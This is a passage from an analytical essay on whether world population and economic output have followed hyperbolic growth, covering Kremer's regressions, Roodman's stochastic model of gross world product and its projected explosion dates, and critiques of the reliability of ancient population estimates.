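Kremer suspects that a break in the relationship around 200 BC causes some of the clustering. In the unweighted data, growth before then appears higher than the later pattern implies, as the rows for 4000 BC and 1000 BC also show. Allowing for breaks at 200 BC and 1970 raises the Durbin–Watson statistic to 1.73 for the period between them. To explain the earlier break, Kremer suggests that early populations may have grown by settling empty land, or that people were still evolving biologically. But his sources also change at 200 BC, from archaeology to estimates that draw on censuses and other written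 records, so the break could come from the data. The weighted regression shows no evidence of a break at 200 BC.

Kremer also reruns the unweighted regression using only the data up to each successive date. Population becomes statistically significant by 4000 BC and stays so until the Roman Empire begins to decline in the second century. It is significant again in 1000 and 1100, then loses significance for three periods because of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. The conquests cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million, and the plague killed about a third of Europeans. After 1500, population is significant except between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War coincided with the collapse of the Ming dynasty.

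When periods are weighted by length, population is significant at every date after 4000 BC, but this is weak evidence that growth kept rising with population. The two earliest periods cover 975,000 of the million years, so they carry about 97% of the weight. Growth in both was almost zero, which forces the fitted line to start near zero. Any faster growth later then produces a positive slope, even if growth jumped once, when farming began, and stayed constant afterwards.

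Kremer points out that random errors in the population figures would weaken the evidence for his model, which predicts faster growth when population is larger. If an estimate is too low, population looks small and the growth that follows looks fast.

Kremer also answers the objection that any rising quantity would fit this record. The calendar year has almost no explanatory power, because population growth accelerated while the years advanced steadily. An exponential function of the year can replace population as the explanatory variable if its constant is chosen well, but he knows of few economic variables that grew that way.

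### Was the trend only the industrial revolution?

Kremer argues that the regressions detect more than the industrial revolution, even though the highest growth rates are all recent. He notes that average growth was already rising before then, from under 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. He adds that population is statistically significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industry affected either.

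The first increase is too large to dismiss. The second is doubtful, and not only because the estimate for the year 1 is uncertain. It also depends on treating everything from 10,000 BC to the year 1 as one period. If we divide that period at 4000 BC, Kremer's own table gives these averages:

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 4 to 7 | 0.009% |
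| 4000 BC to AD 1 | 7 to 170 | 0.080% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.073% |

Over the last 5,600 years of this span, population rose 78-fold while its average growth rate barely changed. If the growth rate had been proportional to population, it would also have risen 78-fold.

*Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, a 2017 defence of hyperbolic growth, quotes and rejects the view that Kremer's growth rates fluctuated around a small constant from 4000 BC. It argues that growth along a hyperbola also stays small for a long time. That is true, but a hyperbola doesn't explain why growth was already so fast when there were only seven million people. With a slope of 0.524 and no intercept, population would have needed about 46,600 years to rise from 4 million to 170 million, but in Kremer's table it took 10,000. The rise from 170 million to 545 million should then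 have taken about 770 years but took 1,600.

Yakovenko reaches a similar conclusion using data up to 2023. He plots one divided by population, which falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity when B is 1, so departures from the hyperbola are easy to see. He finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC, then mild acceleration, and fast hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. This last hyperbola implies a singularity in 2030, close to the estimate made in 1960.

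Yakovenko's equations can be put in the same form as Kremer's line. Before 1700, annual growth was 0.036% plus 0.092 percentage points per billion people. Afterwards it was 0.17% plus 0.38 points per billion. Growth therefore rose with population before 1700 too, but only about a quarter as steeply as afterwards. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues look at growth rates instead of population levels, because a smooth curve through the levels can hide large changes in growth. In their analysis, the 1960 formula describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well. Before that, they find long stretches of exponential growth and more than 500 years around Roman times when population stayed near 200 million. They produced their 206 data points by smoothing scattered estimates from other sources, so they have far fewer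 than 206 independent observations.

Kremer's tests for a break at 1800 give mixed results. He finds none in the full sample, but can find one if he ends the data in 1960. He considers a break plausible because new institutions could have made each person more inventive, or several related inventions could have arrived together. In that case, the link between population and growth could have existed before industrialization and become stronger with it.

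### Kapitza and Korotayev

The physicist Sergei Kapitza changed the hyperbola so that it never reaches infinity. As Yakovenko presents his equation, the number of people added each year is

dN/dt = C / ((t_s − t)² + τ²)

where t_s is the date of the original singularity and τ is a number of years. Long before t_s, τ makes almost no difference and population follows the ordinary hyperbola C/(t_s − t). Near t_s, τ keeps the yearly increase finite, and population eventually levels off at πC/τ. Kapitza's estimate of 42 years for τ put that ceiling at about 14 billion.

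Kapitza's equation gives a single curve for both the acceleration and the slowdown, but Yakovenko finds that it doesn't fit. The yearly increase must peak at t_s, which Kapitza first expected in about 2007 and later, after the increase had begun to fall, moved to 2000. The hyperbola that best fits the previous three centuries has its singularity in 2030, so no single value of t_s can match both the peak and the earlier growth.

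The historian Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues extended the fits to world output. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, use Angus Maddison's figures for AD 1 to 1973. For population in millions, they obtain

N = 163,159 / (2014 − t)

with an R² of 0.9991. That sounds almost perfect, yet the formula gives 81 million people for the year 1, less than half of Kremer's figure. They also try a quadratic hyperbola, which divides by the square of the time left, and its R² is still 0.9963. But it moves the singularity to 2065 and gives a world population of about eight million in the year 1. Modern populations are so much larger than ancient ones that a curve can be wrong by a factor of twenty in antiquity and still score above 0.99.

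A quadratic hyperbola fits world output slightly better than a simple one, with an R² of 0.9986 against 0.9956. Such a small difference would be weak evidence by itself, but Korotayev and Malkov's model also gives a reason to expect it. In the model, the surplus each person produces above subsistence rises in proportion to population, so total surplus grows as the square of population. If population follows a simple hyperbola, total surplus must therefore follow a quadratic one. This corresponds to B = 0.5 for output, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The two curves should also share a singularity, but the fitted dates are 2014 for population and 2006 for output.

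Historians have objected that a single equation for humanity seems to assume that people in ancient China, Hawaii and Tasmania influenced one another, which they did not. Korotayev replies in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* that the curve mainly describes what he calls the World System, a network of societies that began in West Asia about 10,000 BC and contained most of the world's people long before it covered most of the world's land. Tasmania was outside the network, but its roughly 4,000 inhabitants were too few to affect the total.

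Part of his case is circular, because he treats the hyperbolic trend as evidence that the network existed. The spread of crops, livestock, ploughs and wheels across Eurasia and North Africa is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on population estimates. By the first millennium BC, ironworking could spread through the whole network within a few centuries.

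## A model of gross world product with random shocks

Most hyperbolas fitted to historical data come without a margin of error. Korotayev and Malkov's simple hyperbola for world output, for example, reaches infinity in 1987, 14 years after their data end. Such a curve depends only on the date, so a plague or a war is a temporary deviation, after which output should return to the same path.

Roodman instead treats the record of gross world product as one of many histories that the same process could have produced. He studies output because he considers it a better guide than population to the world's capacity to innovate. His technical paper is dated June 2020, and he posted it to a public preprint archive in May 2026 with the data still ending in 2019.

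### Why a shock is more than an error

If output grows exponentially, a disaster that destroys a tenth of it leaves it permanently a tenth below its old path. Under hyperbolic growth the gap widens, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly.

In the earlier example, a population of 100 million grows at 0.1% a year with B = 1. Suppose that at the start a plague kills a third of these people, or a new crop supports a third more.

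| Event at the start | Starting population | After 500 years | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague | 67 million | 100 million | 1,500 years |
| None | 100 million | 200 million | 1,000 years |
| New crop | 133 million | 400 million | 750 years |

The two shocks are the same size, but after 500 years the crop has added 200 million people and the plague has removed only 100 million. Random events therefore stretch the range of outcomes further upwards than downwards. A symmetric error added at the end of the calculation can't reproduce this asymmetry.

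Kremer's regressions add such an error to the average growth of each period, and Roodman points out that this is inconsistent. Suppose Kremer's equation holds exactly for every five-year period, with an independent error each time. Growth over ten years then combines two steps, and the first error changes the population from which the second step begins, so the same equation does not hold for the ten-year period. Yet Kremer applies it to periods that last from a decade to 700,000 years.

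The remedy is to let shocks arrive continuously. In a daily version of the model, output would receive a small random shock each day, which would also affect the next day's growth. Stochastic calculus, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô did most to develop in the mid-twentieth century, describes the limit as the steps become infinitely short. A single rule for how output changes at each instant then determines the probabilities of its changes over any period, whether a year or a millennium. This suits the GWP series, whose figures are unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two and nine between the last two.

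### The equation

Roodman's equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term sY^(1+B) produces hyperbolic growth, as in the earlier equations. Here it stands for output that people reinvest in whatever makes the world more productive. The term δY is a constant percentage gain or loss. It is negative in all his fits, as it would be if knowledge and equipment gradually decayed.

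The last term is the random shock, in which dW is a random change that averages zero. Positive and negative changes partly cancel, so their typical total over a hundred years is only ten times their typical total over one year. σ and the square root determine how large the shocks are at each level of output.

Dividing by Y gives an expected growth rate of sY^B + δ and a typical yearly shock of σY^(B/2). In Roodman's preferred fit, the expected growth rate rises from 0.016% a year at the output of 10,000 BC to 7.1% at the output of 2019, and the typical shock rises from about 0.5% to about 10%. He chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable, and nothing in history or economics requires shocks to grow this way.

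The solution depends on replacing Y with

X = Y^(−B)

X falls as output rises, and it reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Without shocks or decay it falls in a straight line, as one divided by population does in Yakovenko's plots, where B is 1. With them, the equation becomes

dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX)dW

where a, b and c are combinations of s, B, δ and σ. The mathematician William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and financial economists later used it to model interest rates. Its solution gives the probability of any later value of X, starting from an earlier one. Converting X back into Y gives the same probabilities for GWP. Roodman can then search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded sequence of GWP figures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

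The substitution also makes his best-known result easy to follow. With GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, X was 0.00206 in 2019. In the preferred fit it falls by about 0.000072 a year on average, so it should reach zero after about 28 years, in 2047. Without the shocks, X would fall about 12% faster. The shocks delay the singularity because bad ones set growth back more than good ones move it forward. In the table above, the plague delays growth by 500 years, while the new crop brings it forward by only 250.

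### Its basis in growth theory

In his plain-language account, Roodman argues that this one-variable equation, which may look like mere curve fitting, is closely related to the growth models that economists teach. He gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to raise every input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches four units.

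The next generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one and reaches six. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36, having grown fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. This acceleration does not occur in Robert Solow's standard growth model, from the 1950s, because labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model, regardless of output.

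In the technical paper, Roodman shows that as a system of several such inputs approaches its singularity, it behaves more and more like a set of separate equations of the simple hyperbolic type. This is his justification for using one variable. It also lets him translate B into φ_A, his measure of how existing technology affects further research:

φ_A ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

At B = 0.55 this gives 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so it is unclear whether research has become harder or easier over the long run. Roodman accepts that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, which would fit the American figures. The formula assumes that doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output. This leaves no role for scarce land, a large omission for a record made up mostly of farming societies.

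### The estimates

Roodman fits the equation to four versions of the GWP series, which he built from population estimates and Angus Maddison's figures for income per person. The versions differ in their start date and in whether, after 1950, they include every year or only one year per decade plus 2019. The explosion year is the year by which GWP has become infinite in half of the possible histories starting from 2019. Standard errors are in brackets.

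| Start | Data after 1950 | Observations | B | Median explosion year | Chance of never exploding, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | Yearly | 100 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| 1,000,000 BC | Every ten years | 38 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| 10,000 BC | Yearly | 97 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| 10,000 BC (preferred) | Every ten years | 35 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | Less than one in a billion |

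B is many standard errors above zero in every row. A direct comparison also strongly favours the hyperbolic equation over exponential growth with random shocks. But the exponential model has the same underlying growth rate from the Stone Age to the present, which hardly anyone believes. The comparison doesn't rule out the economist Robin Hanson's proposal of several eras of steady growth, each faster than the last.

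Roodman only mildly prefers the last row. He starts in 10,000 BC because the spread of ideas probably changed with the evolution of language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He uses one figure per decade because yearly data include booms and recessions, and output's return to trend after them could make B look too low. The argument is reasonable, but the choice moves the median explosion year by 26 years, well above the standard error of eight.

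Under the preferred fit, the chance that gross world product never explodes, starting from 2019, is about one in 10⁶⁹. The calculation assumes the equation is right, so the result can't count as evidence for it.

To compare his method with Kremer's, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories in which B was 0.552 and sampled each about as sparsely as the real record. He then estimated B from each sample with both methods.

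| Method | Average error in B | Standard deviation of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's | +0.019 | 0.136 |
| Maximum likelihood | −0.0008 | 0.05 |

Kremer's method is nearly right on average but much less precise than Roodman's. The simulated histories came from Roodman's own equation, and he acknowledges that theory guaranteed the result. The test measures how much precision his method adds if the equation is true.

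The estimates change little under some large errors in the ancient data. Roodman reran the preferred fit after dividing the oldest GWP figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, and again after multiplying them by the same amounts. B was 0.49 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, and the median explosion years were 2050 and 2043. Each test moves all the figures in the same direction, so neither shows what would happen if, for example, the estimate for the year 1 were too low and the one for 1000 too high.

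### Population and income per person

Roodman designed the equation for GWP because people reinvest output, but he also fits it to other series. Each fit below starts in 10,000 BC and uses one figure per decade after 1950.

| Series | B | Median explosion year, from 10,000 BC | Median explosion year, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | AD 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | AD 1831 | 2175 |
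| World income per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 6822 BC | 2028 |
| French income per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 6674 BC | 2065 |

B for world population is about the same as for output, and about half of Kremer's estimate. The singularity for population is more than a century later than the one for output because population growth has already slowed. At the 2019 population, the fitted equation gives growth of 1.2% a year, close to the actual 1.1%.

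The fits to income per person fail badly. Income hardly changed for most of the period and then rose steeply within a few centuries, so the equation can produce the rise only with a large B. With B that large, a typical simulated history starting in 10,000 BC reaches infinity before 6600 BC. France represents the world's most advanced economies here because its records are unusually long. Roodman had warned that the equation suited these series less well. People don't reinvest income per person to produce more of it, and in a Malthusian world population growth keeps pushing it back down.

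The same missing mechanism may explain the strangest result for the million-year series, the 98% chance that world output never takes off. In the model fitted to that series, decay outweighs growth whenever output is below about $77 million a year, and the series starts at $50 million. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that starting point. Output exploded within a quarter of a million years in one of them and never escaped decay in the other 98.

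He gives two possible explanations. One is that humanity was very lucky, and people are around to fit equations to the past only in the lucky histories. The other is that the model leaves out too much. The second seems far more likely, because the equation lacks the Malthusian limit, which would have let a small population recover. It also uses the same values of s, B, δ and σ before and after the evolution of language.

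### Where the model misses

The preferred fit does reproduce the general course of history. When Roodman simulates 10,000 histories from 10,000 BC, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This match is less impressive because he chose the equation's parameters to fit the same series. The simulated histories also vary enormously. Of the 20 that Roodman plots in his plain-language account, one has exploded by 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000.

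A stricter test is to forecast each figure from the ones before it. Roodman fits the equation to the data up to 1700, simulates the years to 1820, and does the same for other dates. If the equation were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, in no particular order. But GWP in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile, and the next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The last four, from 1990 onwards, were all at low percentiles. Even in the preferred fit to the whole series, a formal test rejects the hypothesis that successive errors are independent (p = 0.007).

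The reason is easier to see in growth rates. This table compares the growth rate that the preferred fit gives for the start of each period with the average growth rate over that period in Roodman's series.

| Period | Fitted growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
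| 1820 to 1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950 to 1970 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1970 to 1990 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 1990 to 2010 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 2010 to 2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Before 1700, growth was slower than the fitted rate. It then exceeded the fitted rate for nearly three centuries, by the most between 1870 and 1970. Since 1970, actual growth has stayed near 3.5% while the fitted rate has more than doubled. In this comparison, both the industrial revolution and the steady growth that followed look like breaks with the past.

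Roodman accepts much of this. Commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he wrote that he had partly wanted to find out whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be noise around one accelerating trend. He concluded that, within his model, they could not. He found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that the last episode may be over. But he knew of no simple equation that would produce such episodes, and he defended stating exactly how errors arise. Without such a statement, any curve can be made to fit any history by treating every mismatch as error.

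Roodman's model implies that recent world output was far more volatile than it actually was, a flaw his tests don't reveal. In the preferred fit, the typical yearly shock to output was about 5% in 1950 and 10% in 2019. But in his data, output never grew by more than 7.3% or shrank by more than 0.7% in any year after 1950. Roodman recognises that tying the size of the shocks to B may misstate how random history was. For recent decades it clearly does, so the model's forecasts are too spread out and its misses look less surprising than they should.

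### Growth since 2019

Roodman extended his series to 2019 with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund. The Fund later estimated that world output fell by about 3% in 2020, when the pandemic began, and was about 15% above its 2019 level by 2024. The median rise from 2019 to 2024 in the preferred fit is 43%.

Five years of growth can't settle the matter alone. The fitted equation gives roughly a one-in-five chance of growth this slow, largely because it allows for such big shocks. The longer pattern is stronger evidence. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, so adding 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. When he used Brad De Long's GWP estimates up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed.

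The forecast starts from the wrong speed. It uses the level of output in 2019 and ignores how fast output was actually growing. If we leave out shocks and decay, the time left before a singularity is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

At the fitted growth rate of 7.1%, the singularity is about 26 years away. At 2.9%, the actual rate in 2019, it is about 62 years away, which moves it to around 2081. This correction still assumes that growth will start to accelerate again, which it has not done for half a century.

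Roodman's colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the model to estimate when world output would first grow by 30% in a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But Davidson doesn't think the model suits the period since 1900, because its theory assumes that more output leads to more people, and that stopped being true in richer countries in the late nineteenth century.

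### What the infinity might mean

The physicists Johansen and Sornette, who interpret the singularity as a sign of a change of regime, illustrate the idea with a coin spinning on a table. The coin's motion speeds up as it settles, and the idealized equations predict that it will reach infinite speed at a definite moment. Air resistance and contact with the table stop the coin just before then, so the predicted infinity is a correct sign that the motion is about to end.

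They argue that the same is happening to humanity. By their figures, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity they calculate. That is only 4% of the two thousand years their data cover, so they see the slowdown as the rounding-off that friction produces near any real singularity. But growth would also have slowed if the process behind the acceleration had stopped. Their account fits both the acceleration and the slowdown, but it doesn't specify what the new regime would be like.

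They date the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years. Fitting a plain hyperbolic curve with a free exponent to population gave 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, which moved the best estimate to 2056. Adding or removing a few data points at either end gave similar dates in most cases, though not when the data stopped in 1970. A fit to the Dow Jones share index since 1790 gave 2053.

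They consider this agreement remarkable, but they had a lot of freedom to produce it. The oscillations add three adjustable parameters to a model fitted to a short list of population estimates. For the Dow Jones, they rejected most of the fits because the values looked implausible, partly in comparison with those they had found before earlier stock market crashes. The fit they kept projected that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it ended 2020 at about 30,600.

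Roodman adopts their general view of singularities and asks what his own model leaves out that would begin to matter as growth sped up. It omits the time inventions take to develop and spread, so every improvement raises output everywhere at once. These delays would keep output from becoming infinite, but it could still become enormous, and he considers artificial intelligence the most plausible way for that to happen. The model also assumes that people reinvest a fixed share of output, however much their circumstances change.

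The omission he examines most closely is nature. All production uses energy and materials, and the supply of energy from the sun and the earth's interior is limited. He simulates an economy with technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources, at first holding resources constant. Population starts at 1, and technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 each. Output barely changes for many centuries, then explodes after about 1,800 years. If the three smaller inputs start 0.3% lower, at 0.03107, the economy shrinks and never recovers.

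In a second version, resources renew at 0.1% a year and production uses them up. The gradual build-up of resources makes the explosion come about a thousand years earlier. But as output soars, production uses resources much faster than they renew, and the economy collapses to zero.

The simulation shows that a model with accelerating growth need not reach infinite output, so the impossibility of infinite output is no reason to reject all such models. It isn't a forecast of collapse, because Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion himself. It also leaves out how people would respond, for example by switching energy sources.

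Roodman therefore reads the infinity as a sign of instability. When every input depends on output, his equations almost never settle into steady growth. Either growth feeds on itself and accelerates, or decay dominates and the economy shrinks. Steady growth appears only when some input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. In his view, this makes the last two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries harder to explain than the long acceleration before them. He expects a wider range of future outcomes, good and bad, than a projection of recent growth would suggest.

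This conclusion is more cautious than a forecast of 2047, but it still depends on output feeding back into all the inputs, including population. If rising output no longer increases population, one of the feedback loops that made the system unstable is missing. An unstable model would then describe the past better than the present, unless something else replaced population growth.

In his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman also makes an argument that requires little confidence in the model. Its forecasts include histories in which output becomes infinite, so average future output is infinite too, even if we give the model only a tiny weight beside a conventional forecast of slow growth. The arithmetic is correct, but the infinite average comes entirely from histories that have reached the singularity, where the equation must be wrong. A small weight on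 the model is a reason to take very fast growth seriously as a possibility, but its probability depends on how far we trust the equation at levels of output the world has never reached.

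## How reliable the ancient population and output figures are

Every fit described so far, from the 1960 formula to Roodman's model, depends on estimates of how many people lived in the distant past, and for most places and most of that time nobody counted them.

Kremer takes his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas. The atlas's later figures are sums of regional estimates based mainly on written records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Its figures for before 200 BC are based partly on assumptions about how many people a given way of life could support. For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer has only three figures, all from Deevey.

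Deevey put the population at 125,000 in one million BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. He got the second figure by multiplying 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land by an assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre, so it is only as reliable as that density. Robin Hanson dismissed these numbers as decades-old speculation and preferred two newer estimates, but Roodman found neither clearly better. One is Kenneth Weiss's figure of 500,000 people for the period between one million and 500,000 BC, but the area and density he gives multiply to about 9.7 million. When Roodman contacted him, Weiss was quick to assume his paper contained an error.

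The other estimate, 20,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck. This evidence indicates the size of the breeding population from which living people descend. It doesn't cover groups that lived at the same time but left no descendants, so the total population may have been much larger.

Written records improve the later figures, but only for some places. Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones admitting that they had almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. For Burma they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they give populations back to 400 BC. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes their method as "educated guess-work".

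Guinnane infers from the numbers that the compilers filled gaps by working backwards from the first census, giving similar countries the same growth rate, or guessing how many people an economy could feed. As a result, populations exactly double between AD 1 and 1000 in 35% of the 82 countries with figures for both dates.

### Why agreement between the series proves little

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, found that the main series of world population were all quite close together, apart from one estimate for 5000 BC that was about eight times the others. But he warned that this agreement did not show that the series were correct.

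The estimates are similar largely because their compilers copied one another. Even the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), a much more detailed reconstruction built for climate research, takes most of its figures before 1950 from earlier compilations (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*).

| Series | Main source of ancient population figures |
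|---|---|
| Kremer | McEvedy and Jones from 10,000 BC, Deevey before |
| De Long | Kremer |
| Angus Maddison | Mostly McEvedy and Jones |
| HYDE | McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and Massimo Livi-Bacci, who seems to have copied Jean-Noël Biraben |
| Roodman | McEvedy and Jones from 10,000 BC, Deevey before |

McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their world totals matched earlier ones largely by construction. Maddison changed 23% of their figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. For example, he doubled their estimate of Peru's population in 1000.

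Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the consensus figures for world population after 1650 to the statistician Walter Willcox. They think his estimates were probably influenced by his desire to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the worldwide effect of European expansion. Although many published estimates copy earlier ones, the figures for 1750 collected by the U.S. Census Bureau still range from 629 to 961 million.

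### How large the errors could be

HYDE's compilers put their margin of error at 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700 and 75% for AD 1. For 10,000 BC they give 95% in one place, but their population range runs from almost zero to twice the central estimate, which is a margin of about 100%, the figure Roodman uses. The compilers based these margins partly on other published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and they don't state how likely the true values are to fall within them. The table gives populations in millions.

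| Year | Kremer | HYDE | HYDE's range | Other published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 4.4 | Under 0.01 to 8.9 | 1 to 20 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 19 | 2 to 36 | 5 to 20 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 232 | 58 to 406 | 170 to 330 |
| 1000 | 265 | 323 | 176 to 568 | 253 to 345 |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 | 444 to 740 | 410 to 680 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 | 1,571 to 1,710 |

The growth between these dates is what matters for the theory. The two series share sources but imply quite different histories of early farming.

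| Period | Growth per year, Kremer | Growth per year, HYDE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 0.004% | 0.029% |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 0.071% | 0.050% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.044% | 0.033% |
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.12% | 0.087% |
| 1700 to 1800 | 0.39% | 0.47% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.59% | 0.56% |

In Kremer's figures, population grows about sixteen times as fast after 5000 BC as before. In HYDE's, the growth rate rises by only about 70%, because HYDE's population estimate for 5000 BC is almost four times Kremer's. Both series show slower growth in the first millennium AD than in the five thousand years before it, and a clear acceleration after 1700.

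Klein Goldewijk and colleagues accept the early data for their purposes partly because the growth rates look plausible. That may be reasonable for mapping ancient farmland, but data accepted for that reason are a poor test of a theory about growth rates. The figures here are from version 3.2 of the database, whose margins of error Roodman used. Klein Goldewijk (2025) has since released version 3.4 in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2024)*.

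### Output figures made from population figures

Estimates of early gross world product contain all the errors in the population figures, and most of the income figures used to calculate them are also estimated from population.

De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more world income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to estimate income back to one million BC.

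For example, his figure for AD 1 starts from population growth in the three periods around that date, which averages 0.055% a year. Multiplying that by $1,165 gives $64, and adding $340, his figure for a population that is barely growing, gives $404. The calculation uses no evidence about wages, harvests or prices in AD 1.

Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when income was escaping the Malthusian limit, so it may not apply when that limit still held. Maddison's later estimates also contradict it. Income rises from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000 under De Long's method, while Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453.

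De Long's preferred series also multiplies growth in income since 1800 by four, because he estimated that three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then. This lowers his estimate of income in AD 1 from $404 to $109. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also became better and more varied before 1800, by an amount he can't measure.

Roodman uses Maddison's income figures for AD 1, 1000 and 1500, and $400 for 10,000 BC and earlier. For the dates between, he assumes that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. In his series, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 50 million in 1000 BC and 168 million in AD 1. On a logarithmic scale, 1000 BC is about 68% of the way:

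ln(50/4) / ln(168/4) = 0.68

Estimated income per person is therefore 68% of the way from $400 to $467 on a logarithmic scale, or $444. Multiplying by 50 million people gives an output of $22.2 billion.

Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, this method makes output proportional to population raised to the power 1.04, so a hyperbola fitted to output over those years is almost the same as one fitted to population. The method can also get the direction of change wrong. Average income in Europe is thought to have risen after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell.

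He tested the effect of these choices by switching to De Long's output series, with both series ending in 2000. B fell from 0.60 to 0.52. This is a useful check on how to estimate income, but not on the population figures, which De Long took from Kremer.

### Guinnane's critique and the replies to it

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, and his most serious objection is that it can be circular. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from their beliefs about its economy. An economist who then uses population to measure economic success may only be recovering those beliefs. Maddison, for instance, preferred their figures for Africa because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process".

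He also objects that many countries in these studies are not separate observations. The atlas divides Africa into 12 regions, but Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's study of how potatoes affected population has 47 African countries. Economists calculated the figures for most of these countries by dividing regional totals, so every country in a region has the same growth rate. McEvedy and Jones themselves did something similar when they set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's for every date before 1900.

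Better African data are hard to get even for recent centuries. *Writing history backwards or sideways* discusses one approach to the period before 1950, which is to project African populations backwards using growth rates from Indian censuses.

To see whether the divided regions matter, Guinnane reran the potato study without the African ones. The estimated effect was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise. It fell only from 0.033 to 0.030, while its standard error rose from 0.012 to 0.017. When all the divided regions were excluded, the effect was larger and significant. These results are weaker evidence against the study than Guinnane suggests.

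A similar test of Ashraf and Galor's work is more relevant here because their results support the Malthusian half of Kremer's theory. The effect they found remained significant, but its size changed a lot. Their conclusion that better technology made populations denser therefore holds up better than any precise estimate of how much denser.

Economists who use the atlas had already defended it. Ashraf and Galor called the data unparalleled and noted that other researchers treat them as standard, but neither point shows that the figures are accurate. Nunn and Qian argued that random errors in the outcome they studied would not bias their results, and that their method removed any error that was constant over time within a country or common to all countries in a year. Guinnane replies that the errors are neither random nor constant. McEvedy and Jones rounded larger populations more coarsely,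 so even their rounding errors depend on the true population.

Guinnane thinks we can know the size of some historical populations. For England and Wales, the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked backwards from a reliable census using records of births and deaths. They found that population fell slightly between 1650 and 1700, while McEvedy and Jones estimated that it grew by 0.26% a year.

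Kremer and Roodman use world totals in their main results, which avoids the problem of divided regions but not the circularity. Even if compilers assumed that better farming supported more people, that assumption does not imply that more people make technology improve faster.

### Could errors have produced the acceleration?

Kremer's argument that random errors work against his result applies only to errors that are independent from one date to the next. He recognised that the problem would be more serious if the compilers of the figures had a theory of population growth in mind.

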